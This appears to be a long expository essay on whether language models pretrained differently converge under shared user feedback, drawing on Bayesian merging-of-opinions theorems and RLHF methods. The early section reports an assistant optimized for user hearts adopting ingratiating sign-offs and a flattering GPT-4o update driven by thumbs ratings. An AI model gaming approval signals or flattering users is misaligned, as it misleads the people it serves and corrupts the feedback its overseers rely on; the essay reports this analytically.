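# When differently pretrained AI models converge under shared user feedback

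## What it means for models to converge under shared feedback

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token), given the text so far. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the network until it predicts tokens well across a large text collection. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Companies pretrain on different text and with different network designs, so their base models differ before anyone uses them. Once the assistants are released, many of the same people use them, and companies can include those people's ratings and reactions in later training.

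Models that start out behaving differently might come to behave alike under shared feedback, because users' reactions seem to give every company the same evidence. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will stop disagreeing if they watch enough tosses. Statisticians and economists have proved that, under certain conditions, shared evidence brings ideal Bayesian learners, who hold explicit probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, into agreement. But trained networks learn differently, and users' reactions are messier evidence than coin tosses, so each condition of the theorems needs checking before anyone applies them to language models.

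### From base model to assistant

A base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and what look like scraps of web pages. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

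Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The network still learns to predict the next token, but now only on questions paired with good answers. The following stages use preferences. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks one, and from many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

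P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer when it leads by one point. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices.

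In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable while penalizing the assistant for moving away from the reference model it started from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the stored pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

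Developers can collect preferences once or keep collecting them during training. In what Chi and colleagues call offline RLHF, developers train the model on a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers that an earlier model wrote. In online RLHF, they sample two new answers from the current model in each round, collect a preference between them, add it to the data and train again. Two models that write different answers will therefore build up different datasets in online RLHF, even if the same person judges both.

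The judges in these recipes are often annotators who follow written guidelines, whereas deployment feedback comes from the product's users and can be as slight as an emoji reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people leave on about 0.1% of its Meta AI chatbot's messages. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart, then trained an assistant on that prediction alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version that put the most weight on hearts drew 28% more of them than the version that put none. Its tone also became bubblier, and heavy optimization produced sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract hearts. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recounts how OpenAI traced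 an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 partly to an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Same records, same population, same scoring rule

"Shared feedback" can mean three things, which a single exchange can distinguish. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, sees one encouraging answer and one cautious answer, and picks the encouraging one.

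If two companies both train on that stored comparison, their models share records. This happens whenever developers use the same public preference dataset. If each company instead trains on feedback from its own customers, and those customers are similar people or the same people using both products, the models share a population. The feedback then reflects the same tastes but covers different answers, because a habitually cautious model receives ratings of cautious answers while its rival receives ratings of encouraging ones. Models can also share a scoring rule, when both companies score answers with the same reward model or written rubric. The rule would give a particular answer the same score whichever model produced it, though the two models may seldom produce the same answer.

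Reward models trained on the same feedback can still learn different scoring rules. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different base models. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to "Freedom".

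### Measuring the distance between models

Measuring convergence requires a measure of the distance between models. The usual choice in probability theory is total variation distance, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that two measures assign to the same event. For example, if there are two possible answers, and model A gives the encouraging one 70% of the time while model B gives it 40% of the time, the distance between them is 0.3. Total variation distance ranges from 0, when the models' probabilities are identical, to 1, when the models never give the same answer.

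Convergence means that this distance shrinks towards zero as feedback accumulates. For example, A and B might both drift to 60%. A persistent difference means that the distance settles above zero, say with A at 65% and B at 55%, however many more ratings arrive. Polarization means that the two move in opposite directions on the same evidence, such as A up to 80% and B down to 30%. The gap can also grow without polarization. If A goes from 70% to 95% and B from 40% to 50%, the gap widens by half, but both have moved towards encouragement. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2025) uses a directional definition of this kind for two Bayesian agents who see one public signal. Danenberg attributes earlier work's contradictory conclusions about whether rational learners can polarize largely to differing definitions.

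All three definitions describe where a process is heading, but an experiment stops after some number of training steps. If a gap remains at that point, the models may be converging slowly or the difference may persist. Only measuring how the gap changes over time can help distinguish the two.

Whether models have converged also depends on which feature is compared. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard predictions, the top choice, from soft predictions, the probabilities behind it. Which models look most alike can depend on which kind of prediction is used. Suppose three models give the encouraging answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.51 and 0.49. The second model has the same top choice as the first and the opposite one from the third, but its probability differs from the first's by 0.48 and from the third's by only 0.02.

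Models can also be compared on topics that received no feedback. Two assistants might match closely on career advice after a million ratings of it and still differ over "Love" and "Freedom".

Finally, models can be compared by their internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the network. Models with similar outputs can have very different representations, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They studied a class of networks that includes standard language models, in which the probability of an answer depends on how well a vector for the input lines up with a vector for the answer. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, then under a mild condition their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. This isn't guaranteed if the probabilities are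 only nearly equal. The proof takes one network, shuffles which answer vector belongs to which answer, and moves the input vectors to match, so that each input keeps the same most likely answer. Lengthening the answer vectors then puts nearly all the probability on that answer in both networks. This makes their outputs arbitrarily close, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, even though no linear map relates their representations. Nielsen and colleagues also found trained image classifiers that performed about equally well with quite different representations. Convergence as defined above therefore describes the models' behaviour, and we can't infer from it how they work inside.

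Convergence also does not show that the models are right. If users reward flattery, two models can converge on flattery. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge fixed claims as true or false and counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. That number depends on both the models' accuracy and how much their errors overlap. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same 0.5% if their errors are independent, but 5% if the first model also makes all of the second's errors. In the study's tests, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists a shared bias, a memorized shortcut and a preference for options in a certain position on the list among the sources of such agreement.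 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly among more accurate models.

### The argument for convergence

The argument for expecting convergence draws on Bayes' rule. In the odds form of the rule, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

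Suppose two learners are assessing the hypothesis that users want encouragement more than caution. Learner A starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour and learner B with odds of 9 to 1 against. Both see the same user reactions and consider each one twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so each reaction doubles both learners' odds. After ten reactions the odds have grown by a factor of 1,024, to 9,216 to 1 for A and about 114 to 1 for B. A's probability has risen from 0.9 to 0.9999 and B's from 0.1 to 0.991, so the total variation distance between them has fallen from 0.8 to below 0.01. A's odds are still 81 times B's, but this difference now has little effect on what either predicts. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result about the merging of forecasts between learners whose priors give probability zero to the same events.

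Carrying this over to language models takes six premises.

1. The priors are compatible. Neither model rules out entirely a behaviour that the other treats as possible. Had B started with a probability of exactly zero, doubling would have left it there.
2. The models read the feedback alike, so that a given reaction pushes both in the same direction. A heart on a message could count in favour of the advice or of the warm sign-off. Han and colleagues observed that users often leave one to close a conversation on a pleasant note.
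3. Training lets the evidence outweigh the start. Ten reactions sufficed in the example because nothing held the learners back, whereas the usual training objective contains a penalty that does. The scale of post-training may matter too. Lambert gives 147,000 GPU hours for the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, against 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath, though the share of computing that goes to post-training has been rising.
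4. The feedback covers the behaviours on which the models differ. Ratings of recipes carry little information about how to answer a question on euthanasia.
5. The models really receive the same feedback. Two companies that each keep their own logs share at most a population.
6. The feedback does not itself depend on the models. Online training breaks this premise by design, because the answers up for judgment come from the model in training. It also fails if users change their tastes after months with an assistant, or leave for a competitor they like better.

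The fifth and sixth premises are easy to confuse. Two companies could satisfy the fifth but not the sixth by pooling all their records, if those records still consisted of whatever outputs their own models happened to have produced.

Convergence might be provable if all the premises hold. If one fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but the models could still converge for other reasons. Their pretraining text might overlap, or both might be optimized for the same scoring rule and reach the same answer without anything resembling Bayesian inference. The effect also depends on which premise fails. If B in the example had treated each reaction as evidence against the hypothesis, the same ten reactions would have moved the two models further apart. If the reactions had been unrelated to the hypothesis, the gap would have stayed the same.

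### How far pretraining resembles a prior

A Bayesian prior assigns probabilities to explicit hypotheses, and separate likelihoods determine how evidence changes those probabilities. A network's weights resemble a prior in that they yield probabilities over answers, but ordinary training involves no list of hypotheses about what users want.

A model's weights also determine how new feedback changes it. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives how one small reinforcement-learning step on one prompt changes the output on another. To a close approximation, the size and direction of the change depend on how similar the two prompts are, as measured by the network's own features and gradients. If two base models represent prompts differently, the same rating will therefore change their outputs on other prompts differently.

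A second departure from Bayes is that a model may gain confidence from its own samples. Tomihari measured the feature vectors of unrelated samples in two models and found that they pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction. Under the related assumption that the inner products of such vectors are never negative, one component of the update gives its largest boost to the token the model sampled, whatever the context. When the reward is positive, that component strengthens a tendency the model already had. An ideal Bayesian learner gains no confidence from sampling its own beliefs, because the sample is not evidence about the world.

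For an ideal learner, then, the first two premises are independent, because we can change its prior without changing how it interprets the evidence. In a network, the same weights determine both. Swapping the base model changes both at once, so a lasting gap between two trained models does not by itself show whether the prior or the interpretation caused it.

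## When learners with different priors merge

The argument for convergence assumes that the models' priors are compatible. Compatibility has an exact meaning for Bayesian learners, which a simple example with one unknown number can introduce.

Suppose three learners want to estimate the share of users who prefer short answers. They watch the same users choose between a short answer and a long one. All three assume that the choices are independent and that the share stays fixed. Two of the learners start from Beta distributions, a standard family of priors for an unknown share. A learner with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior makes the same estimates as someone who has already seen users choose the short answer *a* times and the long one *b* times. The low learner has a Beta(2, 8) prior and a first estimate of 0.2. The high learner has a Beta(8, 2) prior and a first estimate of 0.8. If users choose the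 short answer *k* times in *n* shared observations, the low learner's estimate becomes (2 + *k*)/(10 + *n*) and the high learner's becomes (8 + *k*)/(10 + *n*). The gap between them is 6/(10 + *n*), whatever the users chose. It falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after 10 observations and to about 0.006 after 1,000.

The capped learner spreads its prior evenly over shares from zero to one half and gives zero probability to any higher share. If 70% of users choose the short answer, the three estimates change as follows.

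| Observations | Low learner | High learner | Capped learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 10 (7 short) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 (700 short) | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.499 |

The capped learner never converges with the other two. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so its estimate rises to one half and stops there. This could not be predicted from the estimates alone after ten observations, because the capped learner is then much closer to the low learner than the high learner is.

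### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem covers far more than Beta priors and independent choices, because each learner may hold any probability measure over infinite sequences of observations. Some events depend on a finite record, such as "the first three users choose the short answer", while others depend on the whole infinite sequence, such as "the long-run share of short choices is above one half".

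A measure Q is absolutely continuous with respect to a measure P if every event to which P gives probability zero also gets probability zero from Q. After n observations x₁, …, xₙ, let dₙ be the total variation distance between the two learners' forecasts of everything still to come:

dₙ = the largest value, over all events A, of |P(A given x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A given x₁, …, xₙ)|

The theorem is that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ tends to zero with Q-probability one. It requires well-behaved conditional probabilities, which always exist when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes. It also requires probabilities that add up over infinite lists of mutually exclusive events. Some decision theorists drop this second requirement, and *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that the theorem can then fail.

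Absolute continuity can hold in one direction without holding in the other. Every event that the low learner considers impossible is also impossible for the capped learner, so the capped learner's measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the low learner's. By the theorem, the capped learner is therefore certain that the two will merge. The low learner's measure is not absolutely continuous with respect to the capped learner's, because the low learner gives some probability to a share above one half, which the capped learner rules out. If the share really is 70%, the capped learner's certainty is mistaken. "With Q-probability one" describes what a learner with measure Q expects and doesn't guarantee anything about the actual users. The low and high learners are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so each is certain of merging with the other.

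The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with worked simulations, follows the ratio Zₙ. This is the probability that Q gave to the first n observations divided by the probability that P gave to them. By P's own reckoning, the expected next value of the ratio always equals its present value. A non-negative quantity with this property (a martingale) must settle down to a limit Z. Absolute continuity ensures that the limit is finite and, with Q-probability one, above zero. The distance between the forecasts is

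dₙ = E[|Z − Zₙ| given x₁, …, xₙ] / (2Zₙ)

where P supplies the expectation E. As the ratio settles, the numerator shrinks to zero while the denominator approaches a positive number, so dₙ goes to zero. Put less formally, if the learners still gave noticeably different probabilities to future events, the coming data would keep moving the ratio. In the example with a share of 70%, the ratio of the low learner's probability to the high learner's settles near (3/7)⁶, or about 1/161. The high learner predicted the record far better overall, but nearly all of that advantage dates from the early observations. After that the two predict almost equally well.

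The theorem doesn't cover a sequence whose long-run share is exactly 0.7, because both learners give that event probability zero. A Beta prior assigns probability zero to any single value of the share. The low and high learners still merge on such a sequence, for a reason QuantEcon takes from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. With enough data, both learners' distributions for the share approach the same narrow bell curve around the observed share.

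### Why it isn't enough to give every text some probability

Language models compute next-token probabilities with the softmax function, whose outputs are always above zero, so a model gives every finite text some positive probability. If two models share a vocabulary, neither gives zero probability to any finite text that the other could generate, so they may seem to meet the condition automatically.

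But absolute continuity also concerns events that no finite text settles. QuantEcon's counterexample uses two learners, one certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other certain that it does so 75% of the time. Both give positive probability to every finite run of tosses, but the first gives probability one to a long-run frequency of 0.30, and the second gives that event probability zero. Since both are already certain, neither learns from the tosses, so their forecasts of the next toss stay 0.45 apart forever and dₙ equals 1 at every stage. Positive probability for every finite text rules out only the case where one learner considers a finite text possible and the other considers it impossible. Even there it may not help much in practice, since a positive probability can be tiny, and fine-tuning has sometimes failed to teach models answers to which they gave low probability.

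The distance dₙ is also very strict, because it covers the whole infinite future. In 1994, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced a weaker notion, weak merging, which requires only that forecasts over any fixed finite horizon converge. One of QuantEcon's exercises shows the difference. Two learners forecast a daily measurement with a standard deviation of 1. One expects an average of 0 every day, and the other expects 2/√m on day m. Their forecasts for tomorrow, or for the next hundred days, become arbitrarily close. But the differences shrink so slowly that their squares add up to infinity, so the two forecasts can always be distinguished with enough future data, and dₙ stays at 1. If the second learner expects 2/m instead, the squares have a finite sum, and dₙ falls to 0.08 after 100 days.

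Weak merging seems the more useful standard for comparing assistants, because users see how two models answer the next few prompts, not the infinite future. It is also easier to achieve. The low learner's forecasts of the whole future never merge with those of someone who knows that the share is exactly 0.7, because the low learner gives that exact value zero probability. But its forecast of the next choice still approaches 0.7. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, require even less, only that forecasts of the near future be close at almost all times. They find that this happens in many cases without absolute continuity, including those where one learner's prior is spread around the other's measure. It does not happen for the two certain coin-watchers.

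### How much agreement the condition already contains

Miller and Sanchirico (1996) object in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* that the theorem's conclusion adds little to its assumptions. They support this objection with a new proof that uses bets instead of ratios.

Suppose one learner is sure that a coin is fair and another is sure that it lands heads 60% of the time. The second learner agrees to receive $9 from the first for each head and to pay $11 for each tail. The second learner expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1 per toss, and the first expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1 per toss, so both want the bet on every toss. By the law of large numbers, each is certain that it will gain an average of $1 per toss in the long run and that the other will not.

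Miller and Sanchirico show that similar bets exist whenever two learners keep disagreeing. If their probabilities for some future event differ by more than a fixed amount ε infinitely often, they can make an endless series of bets, each starting after the last has paid out, with stakes no larger than 2/ε. Each learner is certain of coming out ahead over the series, so they disagree about what is possible, and absolute continuity fails. Assuming absolute continuity therefore means assuming that the learners agree about the outcome of every such series. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that, without some independent account of why people's beliefs would satisfy it, the condition becomes "the economic and behavioral equivalent of convergence".

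They also picture a prior differently, using a tree of all possible histories that branches at each observation. A prior amounts to a list of probabilities for the next branch at every point in the tree, and Bayes' rule only translates between this list and the measure over whole histories. If two people chose their probabilities independently, there would be no reason for those probabilities to become more alike further along the tree. A language model with fixed weights is exactly such a list, since it gives next-token probabilities for each preceding text. Any resemblance between two models' probabilities has to come from how developers trained them, and Bayes' rule adds nothing to it.

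Defenders of the condition have tried to show that it is natural. Kalai and Lehrer, who used the theorem to argue that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other, appealed to a "grain of truth", meaning that the learner's prior is a mixture that gives the true measure positive weight. Others restrict the learners to a countable list of possible histories and assume that both learners give each history positive weight. Miller and Sanchirico answer that the possible measures and histories are uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to all of them. Somebody therefore has to choose the list, and learners who agree on it before seeing any data have already done most of their learning.

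They do grant that absolute continuity is reasonable when both learners take the observations to be independent draws from a process with a finite number of unknown parameters, an important case that Blackwell and Dubins had pointed out themselves. The low and high learners fit this case, with one parameter. The strength of the first premise therefore depends on what the feedback is about. The premise is mild if two models differ only in their estimates of a few quantities, such as how many users like short answers or how many want a warning before medical advice. It is much stronger if the models might differ in any pattern of behaviour across all possible conversations, because then there is no agreed short list of unknowns.

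In 1992 John Earman, despite his own doubts about merging theorems, considered another defence, that agreement about which hypotheses get zero probability may be part of what makes a group a scientific community. The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart reply in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that this settles the matter by definition and leaves open whether real researchers' priors are compatible. They also don't think that rationality requires absolute continuity. Such a requirement would have to name the measure with respect to which everyone's prior should be absolutely continuous, and in large spaces no single measure works for all priors. The condition also fits poorly with ordinary ideas of closeness. Two learners can satisfy it while giving an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but it fails for a learner who gives 0.000001 to an event that the other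 gives zero.

No assumption weaker than absolute continuity guarantees full merging. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if P gives every finite record positive probability and P's forecasts merge with Q's, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. This supports Miller and Sanchirico, since the assumption is nearly equivalent to the conclusion. But any necessary and sufficient condition is equivalent to its conclusion, and such conditions can still be informative. If someone can show on other grounds that two priors agree about what is possible, merging follows. We cannot simply assume that language models' priors agree in this way.

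### Merging or complete disagreement

Nielsen and Stewart also worked out what happens when they require absolute continuity only for finite evidence. Any finite record that has positive probability under P must also have positive probability under Q, but this need not hold for events that only an infinite record would settle. Two language models that both give every finite text positive probability meet this condition.

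Their result uses a standard decomposition from measure theory. Any P can be written as a mixture

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

where Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ is certain of some event to which Q gives probability zero. The weight δ lies between 0 and 1. Nielsen and Stewart prove that P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to the distance dₙ going to 1, the largest value it can take. They call this the Bayesian consensus-or-polarization law. When δ = 1 it reduces to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

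In the example, P could be the high learner and Q the capped one. Only the part of the high learner's prior below one half is absolutely continuous with respect to the capped learner's, and a Beta(8, 2) prior puts about 2% of its probability there. So before seeing any data, the high learner should assign about 2% probability to merging with the capped learner and 98% to complete disagreement. The low learner should assign about 98% to merging and 2% to complete disagreement. QuantEcon simulated 40 runs with a capped learner and one with a uniform prior over shares. After 3,000 observations, dₙ was within 0.004 of 0 in every run with a true share below one half and within 0.004 of 1 in every run with a true share above it.

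The law rules out an intermediate outcome, so P cannot coherently expect dₙ to settle at 0.6. Models can still differ persistently, because dₙ covers the entire future. With a share of 70%, the capped learner's forecast of the next choice settles 0.2 below the high learner's. Over an endless run of choices, even a small constant difference becomes detectable, which drives dₙ to 1. Nielsen and Stewart's "polarization" is also broader than the usual meaning of the word. It applies to the capped and high learners, who end in complete disagreement about the long-run share even though the high learner's estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.7 while the capped learner's rose.

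### Evidence that is itself uncertain

All these results assume that the learners become certain of each piece of evidence. User feedback is often less clear, since a heart on a message may be for the advice or only for the tone.

Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, extends Bayes' rule to such cases. The learner assigns new probabilities to the possible readings of the evidence and leaves everything conditional on those readings unchanged. Let H be the hypothesis that most users want encouragement, and E the event that this user approved of the advice:

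new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not E) × new P(not E)

Suppose the learner considers H 60% probable if the user approved of the advice and 30% probable otherwise. If the heart makes approval 80% probable, the new probability of H is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54. If the learner were certain that the user approved, it would be 0.6.

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, proved that merging extends to uncertain evidence if it is solid, but in general not if it is fluid. Evidence is solid when it fixes the new probabilities themselves, so that both learners assign the same 80% to E. It is fluid when it only shifts each learner's existing opinion, for instance by multiplying the odds on E by four. A learner who started with even odds then arrives at 80%, while one who started at 1 to 4 arrives at 50%. Their new probabilities still reflect their earlier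 disagreement, and more evidence of the same kind may not remove it.

Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, set out the conditions of Huttegger's theorem for solid evidence. One learner's prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, as before, and both must adopt the same probabilities for the possible evidence at every stage. Events with a very small prior probability must also keep a small probability at every later stage, with one bound that works for all stages. Finally, a learner's present probability for any piece of evidence must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. The learners then merge, though not necessarily on the truth. They may both settle on a probability of 0.8, whereas ordinary conditioning on ever more complete evidence would take them to 0 or 1. Stewart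 and Nielsen extend the result from two learners to a family that may include every mixture of a finite number of priors. If those priors all agree about what is possible, and every pair in the family meets Huttegger's conditions, the largest distance between any two members goes to zero.

Companies that process feedback separately may find it hard to assign identical probabilities to the evidence, as the result requires. A rating that two companies both treat as 80% reliable looks like solid evidence. If each company has its own model judge what a heart probably meant, the evidence looks more fluid. A separate obstacle is that learners who agree on what happened can still disagree about what it means for the hypothesis.

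### Speed, and learners that are not Bayesian

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon computed one for learners with Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) priors and a true share of 0.65. The average value of dₙ was 0.52 after 100 observations, 0.18 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 10,000. It falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The gap between the learners' forecasts of the next choice shrinks much faster and is below 0.01 after 1,000 observations.

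Merging can take far longer if one learner's prior gives little probability to values near the truth. QuantEcon also simulated 80 runs in which the true share was drawn from the first learner's prior, which favours low values. After 2,000 observations, the average distance was still 0.30. The slowest runs had true shares below 0.4%, where the other learner's prior put almost no probability. Stronger priors also slow merging. If the low and high learners had started from Beta(200, 800) and Beta(800, 200), their first estimates would still have been 0.2 and 0.8, but the gap after n observations would have been 600/(1,000 + n). Reducing the gap to 0.006 would then take 100,000 observations instead of 1,000. Both pairs of priors satisfy absolute continuity.

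The distance between learners need not shrink steadily either. In a QuantEcon example with five possible outcomes, two learners begin 0.20 apart. The first observation raises the expected distance to 0.23 under one learner's beliefs and 0.30 under the other's, and the second observation brings it to zero. The actual distance after the first observation is either 0.50 or about 0.17, depending on what the learners see. An experimenter who stopped after one observation could therefore see the learners move apart, even though they would fully agree after the next.

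The theorem also covers only learners who condition a single fixed measure on what they observe. In a formal sense, a language model with fixed weights does this as it processes a growing text, because its next-token probabilities are conditional probabilities under one measure over texts. Post-training instead changes the weights, which replaces the measure.

Small departures from Bayes' rule are harmless if they shrink to zero. Stewart and Nielsen point out that a learner whose probabilities stay within 1/n of the Bayesian ones after n observations still reaches the same limits. But the usual training methods don't force a network's departures to shrink this way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that trained models will merge.

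Learners that don't use Bayes' rule can converge even when Bayesian learners with the same starting beliefs would not. Suppose the two coin-watchers, who start at 0.30 and 0.75, instead move their estimates 1% of the way towards the result after each toss, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The gap between them then shrinks by 1% per toss, whatever the result. It falls from 0.45 to about 0.16 after 100 tosses and to 0.003 after 500, although as Bayesians they would have disagreed forever. They converge because each update reduces the influence of their starting estimates. QuantEcon describes a similar effect in Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. If such a chain is ergodic, which roughly means that it keeps mixing through all its states, its long-run distribution is the same from any starting state. This result doesn't depend on absolute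 continuity.

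## When the same evidence drives learners apart

The argument for convergence also assumes that the models interpret the feedback in the same way. A Bayesian learner's likelihoods determine how strongly evidence supports each hypothesis, so two learners with the same prior but different likelihoods can move in opposite directions after seeing the same data.

Suppose two learners each start with a 50% probability that an answer is good, then watch users rate it. The trusting learner assumes that users approve good answers 70% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time, so each approval multiplies its odds that the answer is good by 7/3. The suspicious learner assumes that users reward flattery, approving good answers 40% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time, so each approval multiplies its odds by 2/3. After five straight approvals, the trusting learner is at 99% and the suspicious learner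 at 12%. If users keep approving more than half the time, the trusting learner approaches certainty that the answer is good, and the suspicious learner approaches certainty that it is bad. Yet their forecasts of the approval rate stay close, ending near 70% for the trusting learner and 60% for the suspicious one.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a similar example, which the forum post *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* quotes. Two television viewers are both 90% sure that a drug is safe when a Mr N says on air that it isn't. Both are certain he would say this if the drug were unsafe. One viewer trusts him and thinks there is only a 1% chance he would say it if the drug were safe. The other considers him a troublemaker and puts that chance at 99%. The trusting viewer's confidence in the drug falls to 8%, while the other's stays at about 90%. The same report has left two people who had agreed exactly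 about 80 percentage points apart, although this isn't polarization, because neither became more confident in the drug.

### Slight doubt about the raters

The trusting and suspicious learners are certain of their approval rates. If they had some doubt, the ratings would not necessarily correct them. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even slight doubt can prevent agreement between learners who would have agreed if they had been certain.

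Let ρ be the share of approvals in an infinite run of ratings. A learner with doubts has a probability density f_G(ρ) for this share if the answer is good, and another, f_B(ρ), if it is bad. After infinitely many ratings it knows ρ exactly, and Bayes' rule gives

P(good given ρ) = 1 / (1 + (prior odds that the answer is bad) × f_B(ρ)/f_G(ρ))

The infinite run thus amounts to a single observation, ρ. The learner interprets ρ using the two densities it had before it saw any ratings, and further ratings of the same answer can't correct them. If the densities are positive everywhere, the learners satisfy absolute continuity, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem their forecasts of future ratings merge, but they can still disagree about whether the answer is good.

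In an example like those Acemoglu and colleagues use, one learner is 99% sure that users approve good answers at a rate within half a percentage point of 70%, and bad answers at a rate within half a point of 30%. It leaves a 1% chance that the ratings are uninformative, in which case any approval rate is equally likely. A second learner has the same beliefs, but centred on 72% and 28%. Both start out 50% sure that a particular answer is good. If its approval rate is 70%, the first learner becomes 99.99% sure that the answer is good. The second learner considered that rate possible only if the ratings were uninformative, so it concludes that they are and stays at 50% forever. Before seeing any ratings, each learner is about 99% sure that it will discover the truth and that the other will not.

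The disagreement can persist even as both the doubt and the difference in expected rates shrink towards zero, provided that the ranges don't overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding an arbitrarily small amount of doubt to any model whose learners have no doubt can produce this disagreement. If the learners' priors also differ, a substantial gap remains whatever the approval rate.

To explain why a learner might reasonably ignore a clear majority of approvals, Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would help a candidate for promotion, but 2,000 would make the president doubt that description of the journal. Similarly, a company that saw every user approve every answer might suspect automated accounts. Even if both learners agree that a higher approval rate never counts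 against an answer, arbitrarily small doubts can leave them in lasting disagreement, although neither would be nearly certain of that outcome beforehand.

Only some kinds of slight doubt have this effect. The lasting disagreement shrinks to zero as the doubt does if the learners' densities fall off exponentially away from the expected rate, as a normal curve does, but it remains if they fall off more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Suppose two learners start at 50% and expect users to approve good answers at rates of 60% and 80%. With Pareto densities of exponent 2, each expects a permanent gap of about 0.2, however small the doubt. Slowly falling densities arise naturally when learners are also unsure how much the approval rate might vary.

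Learners with slight doubts can agree closely for a long time before they diverge. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the expected gap between two learners with priors of 2/3 and 1/3. With doubts of about one in a thousand, the gap shrank at first, began to grow rapidly after about 30 observations and eventually approached 5/9.

### Which signals can polarize

Bayesian learners who agree on every likelihood can still polarize if a second unknown affects what the evidence means. Benoît and Dubra (2019) work out in *Apparent Bias* which signals can polarize a pair of learners. In their model, a claim is true or false, and an ancillary question, which by itself has no bearing on the claim, also has two possible answers. In the flattery example, the claim is that the answer is good, and the ancillary question is whether users reward quality or flattery.

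A signal is equivocal if it supports the claim under one answer to the ancillary question and counts against it under the other, as approval does in the flattery example. A signal is unbalanced if it is more probable under one answer to the ancillary question than under the other, whether or not the claim is true. Benoît and Dubra prove that a shared signal can polarize some pair of learners if and only if it is equivocal or unbalanced.

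The claim that capital punishment deters murder illustrates both cases. The ancillary question is whether places adopt it because they expect murders to rise or for unrelated political reasons. A study of two places that adopted it finds that murders rose in one and fell in the other. This result supports the claim if both places had expected a rise, and counts against it if they had not. A second study with the same result raises one person's confidence in the claim from 50.1% to 53.0% and lowers another's from 47.9% to 46.2%.

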